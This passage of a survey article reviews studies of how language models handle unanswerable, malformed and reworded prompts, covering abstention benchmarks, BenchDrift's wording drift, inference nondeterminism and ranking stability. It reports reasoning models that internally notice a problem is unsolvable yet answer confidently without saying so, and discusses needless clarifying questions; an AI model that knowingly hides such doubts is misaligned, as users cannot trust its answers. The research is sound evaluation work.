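| None | 98.0% | 94.3% | 89.3% | 72.3% |
| Rewording | 96.5% | 91.7% | 86.7% | 68.5% |
| Noise | 98.9% | 93.5% | 85.3% | 47.2% (2) |
| Formatting | 98.5% | 94.6% | 81.2% | 73.2% |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6% | 94.7% | 68.3% (1) | 72.9% |
| Extra background | 99.0% | 93.4% | 64.8% (3) | 77.6% |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1% (5) | 74.0% (5) | 69.2% (2) | 56.1% (4) |
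| Unanswerable question | 69.5% (3) | 66.2% (3) | 70.9% (3) | 76.8% (5) |

The harmless changes barely affected the performance of the two strongest models, even at level 5. Conflicting instructions and unanswerable questions each brought all four models below their thresholds. Phi-4-mini, the weakest at arithmetic, did best on the unanswerable questions.

GPT-4o-mini scored the replies to unanswerable questions. A reply received 1 point for explicitly rejecting or flagging the question, 0.75 for expressing uncertainty without rejecting it, 0.25 for staying on topic without either raising the problem or committing to an answer, and 0 for answering confidently. The five levels in this group are different kinds of defect, and the models' average scores differed greatly between them.

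| Level | Defect | Range of scores across the models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Essential information is missing | 92% to 95% |
| 2 | The question cites made-up evidence | 78% to 90% |
| 3 | Nobody can know the value yet | 36% to 74% |
| 4 | The question names something that doesn't exist | 33% to 67% |
| 5 | The premise is impossible | 7% to 8%, but 47% for Phi-4-mini |

On these results, a model would usually notice the missing price but overlook 31 June. The prompt for this group included an instruction not to invent an answer if information was missing or the scenario was impossible. Users rarely add such an instruction, so the scores above 90% may be higher than they would be in ordinary use. The instruction also makes the failures on impossible premises more striking, but the models usually failed there by completing the arithmetic and giving a number. Where the impossible detail doesn't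 affect the sum, as with the date in the pens question, some users would want that number, although it earns no credit under the rubric.

The collapse point means little for unanswerable questions, because the order of the five defects is arbitrary. If impossible premises had been level 1, all four models would have collapsed at level 1. The numbering also distorts the overall results. Across all seven groups, o4-mini's accuracy falls from 98% on unaltered problems to 65% at level 5, and the other models end between 41% and 46%. The drop for o4-mini comes from impossible premises and conflicting instructions, not from extreme damage, since it still handled every harmless change at level 5.

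The study has one author, Golsefid, and covers only grade-school maths. Nobody compared the judge's marks with human ones, and the judge used only three of the rubric's four scores. All four models were small or dated by 2026, so the results can't show how a current frontier model would do.

### Do reasoning models notice what is missing?

A model that works through a problem before answering has more opportunity to detect that a number is missing. Evidence from 2025 suggests that such models do detect the omission but usually answer anyway.

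Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, count a premise as missing if the question has exactly one valid answer with it and none or several without it. They deleted one number from each of 582 GSM8K problems and had people check that the altered problems could not be solved. The table shows how often some of the models abstained and how many tokens they wrote on average.

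| Model | Reasoning model | Abstained | Tokens, number missing | Tokens, intact problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | No | 54.5% | 103 | 156 |
| GPT-4o | No | 46.9% | 202 | 212 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | No | 44.0% | 219 | 246 |
| DeepSeek distilled Qwen2.5-32B | Yes | 24.6% | 2,302 | 519 |
| s1.1-32B | Yes | 16.0% | 5,024 | 1,896 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 16.5% | 3,246 | 1,226 |
| o3-mini | Yes | 23.7% | 1,516 | 384 |
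| o1 | Yes | 55.7% | 838 | 348 |

Three of these models are built on Qwen2.5-32B, which makes them the fairest comparison. The ordinary version abstained on 44.0% of the problems, and the two reasoning versions abstained on 24.6% and 16.0%. But o1, which is also a reasoning model, abstained more often than any other model in the study, so reasoning doesn't have to make a model worse at abstaining.

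In 95.5% of its replies, DeepSeek-R1 expressed doubt that the problem was solvable, on average at about the second reasoning step, but it abstained in only 16.5%. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise finds that reasoning models internally detect that a problem has no solution but omit this from their answers.

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked beyond arithmetic. They tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including questions with missing context, unclear intent, false premises or outdated facts. For three of the datasets, they took existing maths and science questions and kept only the final sentence, so the pens question would become "How much do 12 pens cost?"

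The researchers mainly measured recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Recall ranged from almost perfect on a set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on a set of medical questions. Larger models were hardly better, even when they compared Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, to isolate the effect of reasoning training. Abstention was 24% lower on average after the training. This widely quoted figure rests on only two pairs, and the judge model's labels matched human labels only 88% of the time. When the researchers raised s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy on answerable questions rose while its abstention stayed flat or fell. The limit may have cut off some of its reasoning, since its replies in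 the Fan study averaged about 5,000 tokens. But s1.1 rarely abstained in that study either, so the limit is probably not the main cause of its low abstention.

Both groups suspect that models learn to answer broken questions from training that rewards only a correct final answer, since it never rewards them for pointing out the flaw. Kirichenko and colleagues have the more direct evidence. They tested published copies of Tülu 3, an open model, from successive stages of its training, and found that abstention fell after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. Fan and colleagues showed that a model can also pick up this behavior by imitating another model. After they trained a small Qwen model on just 50 of DeepSeek-R1's replies to unsolvable formulas, it wrote longer replies and abstained less.

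### What newer studies add

Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, compared reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Even with a warning in the prompt that information might be missing, every reasoning model did worse at abstaining on unanswerable questions than at answering the others. Four of the six ordinary versions did better at abstaining than at answering. This supports the 2025 finding with evidence from more than two pairs of models, although all the models tested here are fairly small open ones.

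The reasoning models needed at most about a quarter of their written reasoning to identify the gap. Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore trained several of them with a reward that penalises reasoning after the model has worked out whether anything is missing. Abstention performance rose by 14.7% on average, the reasoning became 44% shorter, and the models kept their ability to answer intact questions.

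The researchers also tested 83 people, who identified unanswerable questions well above chance and spent about as long on them as on answerable ones. All of the reasoning models abstained less reliably than the participants did. However, the participants had an easier task because they saw examples beforehand and chose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable", whereas the models had to raise the problem in a free reply.

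"I don't know" is often not the most useful reply to a question with a missing number. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, score five kinds of reply from 0 to 100. Applied to the pens question without its price, their scale looks like this:

| Reply | Score |
|---|---|
| "8 euros." | 0 |
| "Assuming that three pens cost 2 euros, 8 euros." | 25 |
| "The question can't be answered, because the price is missing." | 50 |
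| "Four times the price of three pens." | 75 |
| "How much do three pens cost?" | 100 |

On 274 questions with missing or altered premises, GPT-5 averaged 20.1, the best result among nine existing models. An average below 25 means many of its replies invented the missing information.

Tong and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B on intact problems only, rewarding correct answers. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 83.7% to 93.9%, while its score for missing premises fell from 22.8 to 8.7. The training may partly have undone their earlier preparation of Qwen with synthetic data they had made, so the fall isn't clear evidence that such training does harm. Llama-3.1-8B had no such preparation, and the same kind of training raised its score for missing premises slightly, from 3.3 to 6.2.

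When the prompt told Qwen to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, its score for abstaining on two other sets of unanswerable questions rose after the training on intact problems, from 72.6% to 74.1% on one and from 45.8% to 52.1% on the other. In this case the training seems to have made the model less inclined to raise a problem unprompted, but no less able to recognise one.

When about 30% of the training problems had a missing premise and the reward followed the ranking in the table, Qwen's score rose to 51.7, with 91.5% on GSM8K. Another version, trained to say "I don't know", did so correctly on 95.2% of the questions in one set. Training alone therefore brought the error rate below 10%, but this doesn't yet refute *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, because the questions were all maths word problems and the prompt gave the model the option not to answer. The results do suggest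 that reasoning training harms abstention mainly because developers have left broken questions out of it.

Tests on newer commercial models give similar results. Arena describes Peter Gostev's BullshitBench v2 as a set of 100 questions that use real terms from fields such as law and medicine but make no sense. Across 88 combinations of model and reasoning level, the share of questions that models clearly rejected ranged from 2% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest share, but it was also one of the three judges, which makes its lead less certain. GPT-5.4 reached 48% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 37%. In several model families, reasoning lowered the share. In a critique also titled *BullshitBench v2*, Ashita Orbis objects that the scoring rewards blunt refusal as well as the ability to spot nonsense.

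When a system can take actions, an unanswerable request can lead it to take a wrong one. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six models on 6,069 robot instructions, each paired with an image. The models abstained in 41.3% of cases when the object in the instruction was missing from the scene, but in only 2.6% when the instruction could refer to several objects. Raising GPT-5.4's reasoning level made it abstain less often.

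### The cost of asking too often

A model could pass any test made up only of unanswerable questions by never answering. A test of abstention therefore also needs questions the model should answer, including malformed ones whose meaning is clear. If a user writes "Pesn cost 2 euors for 3", asking whether "pesn" means "pens" wastes the user's time.

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tests whether models abstain only when the right answer is missing. Each of its 194 questions has an option to abstain and appears in two forms, one with the right answer among the options and one with a wrong answer in its place. Abstaining on the first form is a false abstention, and choosing any answer on the second is a false commitment. A model that always or never abstains fails half of the test.

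So far, models seem to err towards answering. Most of the models that Fan and colleagues tested abstained on no more than 1.4% of the intact GSM8K problems. Kirichenko and colleagues found that models were generally right to abstain when they did. Tong and colleagues varied the share of training problems with a missing premise and found that training can shift this balance, but with a trade-off.

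| Share of training problems | Missing-premise score | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.3 | 92.5% | 63.3% |
| 30% | 43.8 | 90.1% | 60.8% |
| 50% | 53.2 | 82.1% | 52.6% |

The last two columns show accuracy on intact problems, from grade school to competition level. Needless abstention may account for only part of the losses, because a model trained on more broken problems has fewer intact ones to learn from.

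Even a low rate of needless questions can annoy users, because most real prompts are probably answerable. If 20 of every 1,000 prompts lack something essential, a model that catches 90% of these and asks needlessly about 5% of the rest will ask 18 useful questions and 49 needless ones. On a benchmark of 1,000 prompts where half are unanswerable, the same model would look excellent because it would ask 450 useful questions and only 25 needless ones.

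The right balance also depends on how serious a mistake would be. Tong and colleagues rank an explicit assumption below a refusal. But a user who sees "Assuming that three pens cost 2 euros, 8 euros" can correct the price if it is wrong, and otherwise has the answer without another exchange. If the system is about to place an order, asking first is safer. Tsvilodub and colleagues similarly hold that models should abstain only when it is critical, not whenever a request leaves something open.

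### A specification for malformed input

Developers who want to test their own product have to turn these judgments into rules. LatticeFlow's *Malformed Inputs*, a page from a company that sells AI testing, shows one way to do it. It reports no results for any model. The test covers six types of input:

- **No content:** empty messages, spaces or a single character.
- **Wrong length:** very long pasted text, or a message that stops in mid-sentence.
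- **Non-text noise:** floods of emoji, invisible characters or broken encoding around a real question.
- **Unexpected language:** mixed or unsupported languages, or a language in an unusual script.
- **Structured noise:** a request buried in pasted data or web code.
- **Gibberish:** random typing, or jumbled words that only look like a request.

The test measures two kinds of failure separately. The request failure rate is the share of messages for which the system returns no output, for example because the service rejects an empty message. The graceful handling rate is the share for which, according to a judge model, the system recovered the real request or, if there was none, asked for one. A single failure rate would not distinguish a service that crashes on a tenth of the messages, which needs a software repair, from one that replies to every message but invents a request in a tenth of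 its replies.

In one of LatticeFlow's examples, the user types random letters and the assistant starts to cancel a booking, which counts as a failure. In another, invisible characters and rocket emoji interrupt a question about changing seats, and the assistant passes because it helps with the seat. A system that always asked for clarification would therefore fail on recoverable messages. But the judge checks only whether the system engaged with the message appropriately and doesn't penalize made-up details, so a reply of "9 euros" to the misspelt pens question could pass. The six types don't include fluent questions with a missing number, a contradiction or an impossible premise, so the test would also miss the failures that Golsefid and Tong and colleagues found.

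LatticeFlow presents the test as a response to Article 15 of the EU AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk AI systems must be resilient to errors, inconsistencies and faults, and their instructions for use must state how accurate they are. Paragraph 4, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, calls for systems to be "as resilient as possible" to faults, including those arising from their interaction with people. An amendment has moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Garbled or empty messages plausibly count as faults of this kind, but the article leaves developers to decide when a system should ask a question instead of answering.

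## Is it still the same question, and how much is chance?

If a model's answer changes after a prompt is reworded, that is evidence of prompt sensitivity only if the question is still the same and the answer was unlikely to change without the rewording. If the new wording leaves out the price, for example, the model should stop answering "8 euros". A model that is right only some of the time can also fail by chance under any wording.

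### Rewording along four axes

Both doubts apply to a striking result in *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026). The paper introduced BenchDrift, an IBM tool that rewords benchmark problems and counts how often a model's answer changes between right and wrong. It rewords along four axes, shown here with invented versions of the pens question.

| Axis | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
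| Linguistic | Style | Would you be so kind as to work out the cost of 12 pens, if pens cost 2 euros for 3? |
| Referential | The things named | Pencils cost 2 euros for 3. How much do 12 pencils cost? |
| Pragmatic | Tone and setting | You are an artist stocking your studio. Pens cost 2 euros for 3. How much do 12 pens cost? |
| Structural | Organisation | pack_price = 2, pack_size = 3, pens = 12. What is the total cost? |

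Thakur and colleagues took 500 problems from each of GSM8K, MMLU and MATH-Hard (a set of harder maths problems). One language model wrote the rewordings. Another, GPT-OSS-120B, judged whether somebody who saw only the new wording would reach the same answer, and the program discarded any rewording that failed. Eight open models with 7 to 34 billion parameters then answered every remaining version once, at temperature zero and with written reasoning, and a judge model marked the answers.

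Positive drift is the share of problems that a model gets wrong as originally worded but right under at least one rewording. Negative drift is the share it gets right originally but wrong under at least one rewording. So

best case = reported accuracy + positive drift

worst case = reported accuracy − negative drift

Phi-4 scored 93.4% on GSM8K with the original wording. Its positive drift was 5.8 points and its negative drift was 55.2 points, so its best case was 99.2% and its worst was 38.2%. The table compares it with three of the other models.

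| Model | GSM8K: worst | Reported | Best | MATH-Hard: worst | Reported | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 38.0% | 94.8% | 99.0% | 16.2% | 61.8% | 93.6% |
| Phi-4 | 38.2% | 93.4% | 99.2% | 15.2% | 58.8% | 83.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.8% | 82.6% | 97.4% | 0.8% | 26.0% | 69.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.8% | 48.4% | 91.2% | 0.0% | 9.0% | 46.6% |

Over all eight models and three benchmarks, the best case averages 74.7 points above the worst.

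Thakur and colleagues conclude that the scores of the best models depend most on wording, because strong models lose far more answers than they gain when questions are reworded. Much of this pattern follows from how losses and gains are defined. Mistral-7B gets only 9.0% of MATH-Hard right as originally worded, so it can lose at most 9.0 points, and it loses all of them. Phi-4 can gain at most 6.6 points on GSM8K, and it gains 5.8.

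### Did the rewording change the problem?

In the paper's example of a failure, the task is to find the total thickness of four books, given the thickness of two and comparisons that determine the other two. The correct answer is 188 mm. Phi-4 solves the original problem and three rewordings. A fourth rewording turns the problem into a series of questions, from "How much less thick is the third book than the second book?" to the total thickness of all four, and Phi-4's output is that there is too little information.

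The paper shows only part of this version, and that part contains no measurements. If the full version had none either, Phi-4 was right to abstain and the judge marked a good reply wrong. If the measurements were in the part left out, Phi-4 did fail. The case matters because this kind of rewording, called interrogative expansion, was the most damaging of the 32 transformations. Pooled over all models and benchmarks, it broke 48.9% of previously correct answers.

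For longer problems, the list of transformations also includes "content removal" and "added ambiguity". Removing content can delete a fact that the solution needs, and ambiguity can create a second valid answer. An appendix lists the transformations under different names, including "resolve ambiguity", so it is unclear what the program did. The validator should have discarded rewordings that became unanswerable, but nobody checked its results against human judgments. Thakur and colleagues acknowledge this and call it the most important open question about their exact figures.

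They repeated the experiment with other models in the supporting roles. With Mistral-Large as both validator and judge, average negative drift fell from 45.9% of problems to 36.2%, so about a fifth of the measured losses depended on which models did the checking and marking. The order of the models from most to least fragile hardly changed, which gives some support to comparisons between them. But several language models could make the same mistakes and still agree.

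Other teams have asked people whether rewrites keep their meaning. For *Adaptive Distraction* (2025), students compared 800 altered questions with the originals and judged the answer unchanged for 99.0% of those from TruthfulQA but only 91.0% of those from CommonsenseQA. For *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), five people checked about 1,250 pairs of paraphrases, and agreement that the two questions meant the same thing exceeded 92% on every dataset. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) instead used a language model, GPT-5.4, which found no altered intent in 196 rewritten texts. This check has the same weakness as BenchDrift's validation.

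Checking a random sample of rewrites can give too favourable a picture, because faulty rewrites are probably more common among those that made a model fail. *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) therefore had people check apparent failures. With Qwen2.5-32B as the filter, 98.00% of these were genuine, compared with 90.67% with GPT-4o-mini. *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025) had annotators answer the altered questions themselves rather than judge their meaning, and let them leave a question blank if they thought it had no answer.

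Even a low rate of faulty rewordings can greatly reduce worst-case accuracy when one failure is enough to count an item as wrong. Suppose each item has 20 rewordings, and 3% of all rewordings, scattered at random, change the answer. Then 1 − 0.97²⁰, or 46%, of the items have at least one faulty rewording, and a model that never made a mistake would have a worst-case accuracy of 54%. Romanou and colleagues found a much lower rate for typos and similar damage, five in 2,400, at which the same model would get 96%. BenchDrift's rate is unknown, but a rate of just under 5% would reduce a perfect model's worst-case accuracy to 38%.

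Some of the failures do look genuine. In one problem, apples cost $3 and oranges $5, and John buys four apples and two oranges. Qwen3-8B got this right but failed when the fruit came from a grower at a farmers' market, although the numbers and the answer, $22, were the same. Its results need some caution, however, because it scored only 48.0% on GSM8K, far below the 87.6% of the older Qwen2.5-7B. Something in the setup, perhaps a limit on reply length, may have caused it to miss answers regardless of the wording.

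### What a worst case of 38% means

Now suppose that every rewording is sound. Take an imaginary model that is right 95.5% of the time, independently on each of 21 phrasings (the original and 20 rewordings). The share of items on which it is right every time is

0.955²¹ = 0.38

This model's best case is almost 100%. These figures are very close to Phi-4's, but a user who types any one of the phrasings has a 95.5% chance of getting a right answer from this model.

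The result depends on the number of phrasings. Thakur and colleagues give an average of 20.2 rewordings per problem in one place and roughly 13 in another, and note that MMLU problems have more than the maths problems. With 13 rewordings and the original, an accuracy of 93.4% on each phrasing, which is Phi-4's reported score, is enough to produce a worst case of 38%.

A model that handles nearly every wording well could therefore still have a worst case of 38%, so the worst case doesn't measure how much a typical rewording hurts. The calculation doesn't prove that Phi-4 is such a model. It also doesn't prove that Phi-4's failures are random, since a model could fail for a definite reason on a different 5% of the wordings of each problem. The worst case is still informative for someone who needs a system to cope with every wording, provided that the rewordings are valid and their number is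 stated.

Independence is also only an assumption, and it clearly fails for weaker models. A model with an independent 48.4% chance of answering each phrasing correctly would almost never get all 14 phrasings of a problem right, but Mistral-7B did so on 2.8% of the GSM8K problems. Some problems must be much easier for it than others.

*Hallucination-R1* (2026) reports counts that can be compared with this arithmetic. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, answered factual questions and paraphrases of them. With one paraphrase per question, it failed 84 times (34.0%). When failing any of five paraphrases counted as a failure, the total rose to 182 (73.7%), because the same model had more chances to fail. If the failures had been independent, the second rate would have been 1 − 0.66⁵, or about 87%, so some of them must have clustered on the same questions.

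Thakur and colleagues do not report mean accuracy over the rewordings, the most useful figure missing from the BenchDrift study, although they collected the answers needed to calculate it. With 20 rewordings per problem, the published figures are consistent with a mean for Phi-4 on GSM8K of anything from 38.5% to 96.4%. The mean would be near the bottom of that range if Phi-4 answered the problems it lost incorrectly under all 20 rewordings, and near the top if it answered each incorrectly under just one.

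Pooled over all models, the result changed in one direction or the other on 67.2% of problems when every rewording was counted, but a single random rewording revealed only 30% of these changes. One rewording therefore changed the result on about 20% of problems, with gains offsetting some of the losses. These figures suggest a substantial effect, but a much smaller one than the gap of 74.7 points implies.

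Losses also varied greatly by transformation. Adding whitespace broke 11.7% of correct answers, while interrogative expansion broke 48.9%. Gains can't offset a loss as large as 48.9%. The models got about 59% of the original problems right on average, so losing 48.9% of those lowers the score by roughly 29 points. The highest recovery rate the paper mentions for any transformation is 21.6% of wrong answers, which would add about nine points.

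The models largely agreed on which transformations broke the most correct answers, with an average pairwise rank correlation of 0.77. Chance alone would not produce such agreement, but transformations that often spoil the problem would, because they would mislead every model.

### Why identical prompts can produce different replies

Thakur and colleagues ran the models at temperature zero, which they say removes sampling noise, but a model can still give different replies to the same prompt at that setting.

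The remaining variation comes from rounding. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can affect the result. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because each 4 disappears in rounding, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. A language model adds a great many numbers for every token, and adding them in a different order can slightly change the final probabilities.

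Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why the order of the additions changes. A server usually processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, affects how the hardware divides up the additions. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) notes that the computation can be deterministic for a given batch and still differ between the batches a request might land in. Fixing the random seed controls the sampling but doesn't prevent this variation.

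Thinking Machines Lab sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave "New York City". After the researchers changed the software so that the order in which it added numbers no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the change increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42.

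Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, separated the effect of batching from the effect of rerunning a prompt. When they ran each text twice on its own through a very small Qwen model, the model's top choice of token never changed. When they ran the same texts in batches of 32, the top choice changed at 62 of 32,640 positions (0.19%), and in every case the two leading tokens had been nearly tied. Such changes accumulate over a long reply. On GSM8K, 53.8% of a small model's replies differed in at least one token between a batch of one and a batch of 32. Testers can miss the problem by accident, since for one model batching made no difference to texts of exactly 512 tokens.

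A different token does not always lead to a different answer. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on accuracy in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* by running four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 combinations, in percentage points, with numbers stored in the common 16-bit format (bfloat16) and in the more precise 32-bit format.

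| Model | AIME 2024, 16-bit | AIME 2024, 32-bit | MATH500, 16-bit | MATH500, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the 9.15 points correspond to fewer than three of them. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's standard deviation was about one point. The two DeepSeek models are reasoning models, which write much longer replies and so have more opportunities to diverge. In one example, "know" was more likely than "have" as a model's next word on one setup (49.75% to 43.91%), while on another "have" led by a hundredth of a percentage point. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) likewise finds that rounding matters for tokens with probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8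 and is negligible for those near 0 or 1.

Here too, many answers can change while the score stays steady. If the changes on different items are independent, the variance of the score is the average of q(1 − q) divided by the number of items, where q is the chance of a right answer on an item. For Qwen2.5-7B, a standard deviation of 0.83 points on 500 items implies that q(1 − q) averages 0.034. The chance that an item is right in one run and wrong in the other is 2q(1 − q), so about 7% of the answers would change between right and wrong from one setup to another.

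The BenchDrift study also tested Qwen2.5-7B, using the same serving software, vLLM. About half of those changes, or 3% to 4% of all answers, would be losses. That is too few to explain the damage from interrogative expansion, but it might account for part of the 11.7% of correct answers lost when whitespace was added. The comparison is rough because Yuan and colleagues varied the hardware as well as the batch.

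Chance losses also build up in a worst-case figure, just as other losses do. A direct control would run each original problem as many times as it has rewordings and calculate a worst case from those runs alone. Zhang and colleagues corrected for noise in a similar way in *The Illusion of Robustness*, but the BenchDrift study has no such control.

### How much variation comes from the prompt, and how much from chance?

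Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, repeated every prompt 100 times to separate the effect of the prompt from chance. They used ten prompts to ask 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, and kept each provider's default settings, so the models sampled their answers. An automatic system rated the originality of the ideas from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted the ideas. They then divided the variance in each measure among its sources.

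| Source of variation | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Choice of prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Combination of model and prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeating the same prompt | 10.6% | 33.7% |

These shares give an estimate of how much of a prompt's apparent effect would be chance in a study with a single reply per prompt. Within one model, the differences between such replies come from the sources in the last three rows. For the number of ideas, these rows add up to 48.7%. Repetition accounts for 33.7 percentage points of that, so about 69% of the apparent effect would be chance. For originality, the same calculation gives 18%.

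Five of the ten prompts asked for something different from the basic request. One told the model that it was the most creative person on the planet, and another told it to avoid generic ideas. The 36.4% for originality therefore does not measure prompt sensitivity in the sense used here. Four other prompts made minor changes to the basic prompt, including a rewording and random spelling errors, and originality was similar to that of the original. But one of these four, a format change that banned titles and colons, reduced the number of ideas.

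*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) sets a stricter condition for this kind of calculation. All versions of a prompt must measure the same thing, so the task, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring must stay fixed. The five more ambitious bottle prompts would probably fail it. The bottle study also covers only one creative task with no right answers, so its percentages can't be applied to benchmark accuracy.

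*ReasonBENCH* (2025) attributes only 0.6% of the variance on reasoning tasks to repeated runs when comparing models, and 1.2% when comparing reasoning strategies. Chance may matter more than these shares suggest, because they seem to cover only whole runs that go better or worse than others. Gains and losses that cancel out within a run would be part of the unexplained variance, which was about a quarter of the total.

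### Do artificial errors resemble real ones?

A rewritten prompt can keep its meaning and have an effect well beyond chance, but still be unlike anything people type. Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2026) compared random character errors with errors modelled on those of real writers in *How Important is ‘Perfect’ English for Machine Translation Prompts?* They gave six models 500 passages to translate for each of three language pairs, and put errors only in the instruction, leaving the passage and the language names unchanged.

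The realistic misspellings follow a published classification of errors by native speakers and learners, such as confusing "s" with "c" or "ie" with "ei". Other versions imitated spelling by ear, learners' phrasing and casual style. To compare kinds of error, the researchers measured how similar each faulty instruction was to the clean one and correlated this with translation quality. A high correlation means quality fell consistently as the instruction became less similar to the clean one.

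| Errors in the instruction | Example | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters | Reaajaky fgo trormm German ttk English | 0.77 |
| Spelling by ear | Tranzlate thees from German to English | 0.75 |
| Casual style with misspellings | | 0.65 |
| Realistic misspellings | Tranzlate dhiss from German to English | 0.49 |
| Learner's phrasing with misspellings | | 0.44 |
| Casual style | English version of this pls | 0.44 |
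| Learner's phrasing | Make this text in English from German | 0.18 |

Random errors were more strongly related to quality than realistic misspellings were. Schmidtová and colleagues suggest that models have seen realistic errors in their training data but not random ones. A test that scrambles characters at random may therefore exaggerate the harm from ordinary typing. But spelling by ear was related to quality almost as strongly as random errors were, so not all realistic errors can be called mild.

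These correlations measure how regularly quality falls, not how far. They are also averages over four instructions that behaved quite differently. For realistic misspellings, the correlation was 0.71 with one instruction and −0.01 with another. One instruction worked better in learner's English, with a correlation of −0.67, perhaps because its original wording was poor. The choice of instruction affected quality more than the vast majority of realistic errors did, but a normally better instruction could do worse than a weaker one if it contained many mistakes.

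The errors mostly made models worse at following the instruction and did less harm to the translation. Models added remarks such as "here is your translation", repeated the source text or replied in the wrong language. The extra text lowered the automatic scores, although some users might not mind it. The exception was GPT-4o-mini, whose lower scores more often reflected worse translations. Models often translated correctly even when the instruction was illegible to a person, since the passage and the names of the two languages were intact. This may not hold for a maths problem, where errors can damage the information needed for the answer.

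Even the realistic errors in this study are artificial. A program produced the misspellings, and a language model wrote the phonetic, learner and casual versions, partly because examples from real learners are hard to find. The misspellings followed observed patterns, but the researchers set their rate by hand, up to a 40% chance per character. Neither this study nor Brittlebench, which also adds typos at a high rate, measures how often real prompts contain that many errors.

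## Do stronger models and model rankings hold steady?

Researchers who think prompt sensitivity is a fading problem predict that better models are less sensitive. They also predict that rankings hold even when scores fall, because changing the prompt lowers every model's score by about the same amount. If this second prediction is right, most of the effect would be b rather than c in the notation used earlier.

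### How far rankings move

In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) changed details of multiple-choice benchmarks such as MMLU, including the order of the options and the method of selecting an answer. These changes moved models by up to eight places in the rankings.

Two later studies reworded the questions instead, and they seem to disagree. Both compare rankings with Kendall's tau,

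τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

where C is the number of pairs of models that keep their order and D the number that reverse it. Twenty-three models form 253 pairs, so a τ of 0.9 means that about 13 pairs reversed.

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 34 models on nearly 53,000 questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks. GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases of each question, leaving the answer options unchanged. The researchers then built 1,000 versions of each benchmark by randomly choosing either the original wording or one of the paraphrases for each question. They ranked the models by their median score across these versions and compared this ranking with the original one. The two rankings were similar on all six benchmarks, with a rank correlation (τ) above 0.9.

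Most scores fell when the questions were reworded. On MMLU, 28 models did worse on the reworded questions, five did about the same and one did better. It is hard to judge the size of the losses from that count, because the random versions of a large benchmark give almost identical scores, so even a drop of a fraction of a point stands out. The published averages don't settle the size either. The models averaged 54% on the paraphrases. On the originals, they averaged 59% if the six benchmarks are weighted equally, but only 55% if every question is.

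*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on three benchmarks: MMLU, SQuAD (finding the answer to a question in a passage) and AMEGA. AMEGA has 135 open questions about 20 clinical cases, and a language model marks the replies against medical guidelines, with up to 50 points per case. Llama-3.3-70B made two altered versions of each benchmark, one with words replaced by synonyms and one with the same words but rearranged grammar, such as active sentences turned into passive ones.

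| Benchmark | Change | Average drop | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Synonyms | 7.7 points | 0.98 |
| MMLU | Grammar | 1.6 points | 0.99 |
| SQuAD | Synonyms | 3.4 points | 0.93 |
| SQuAD | Grammar | 2.7 points | 0.87 |
| AMEGA | Synonyms | 1.25 points out of 50 | 0.89 |
| AMEGA | Grammar | 0.54 points out of 50 | 0.87 |

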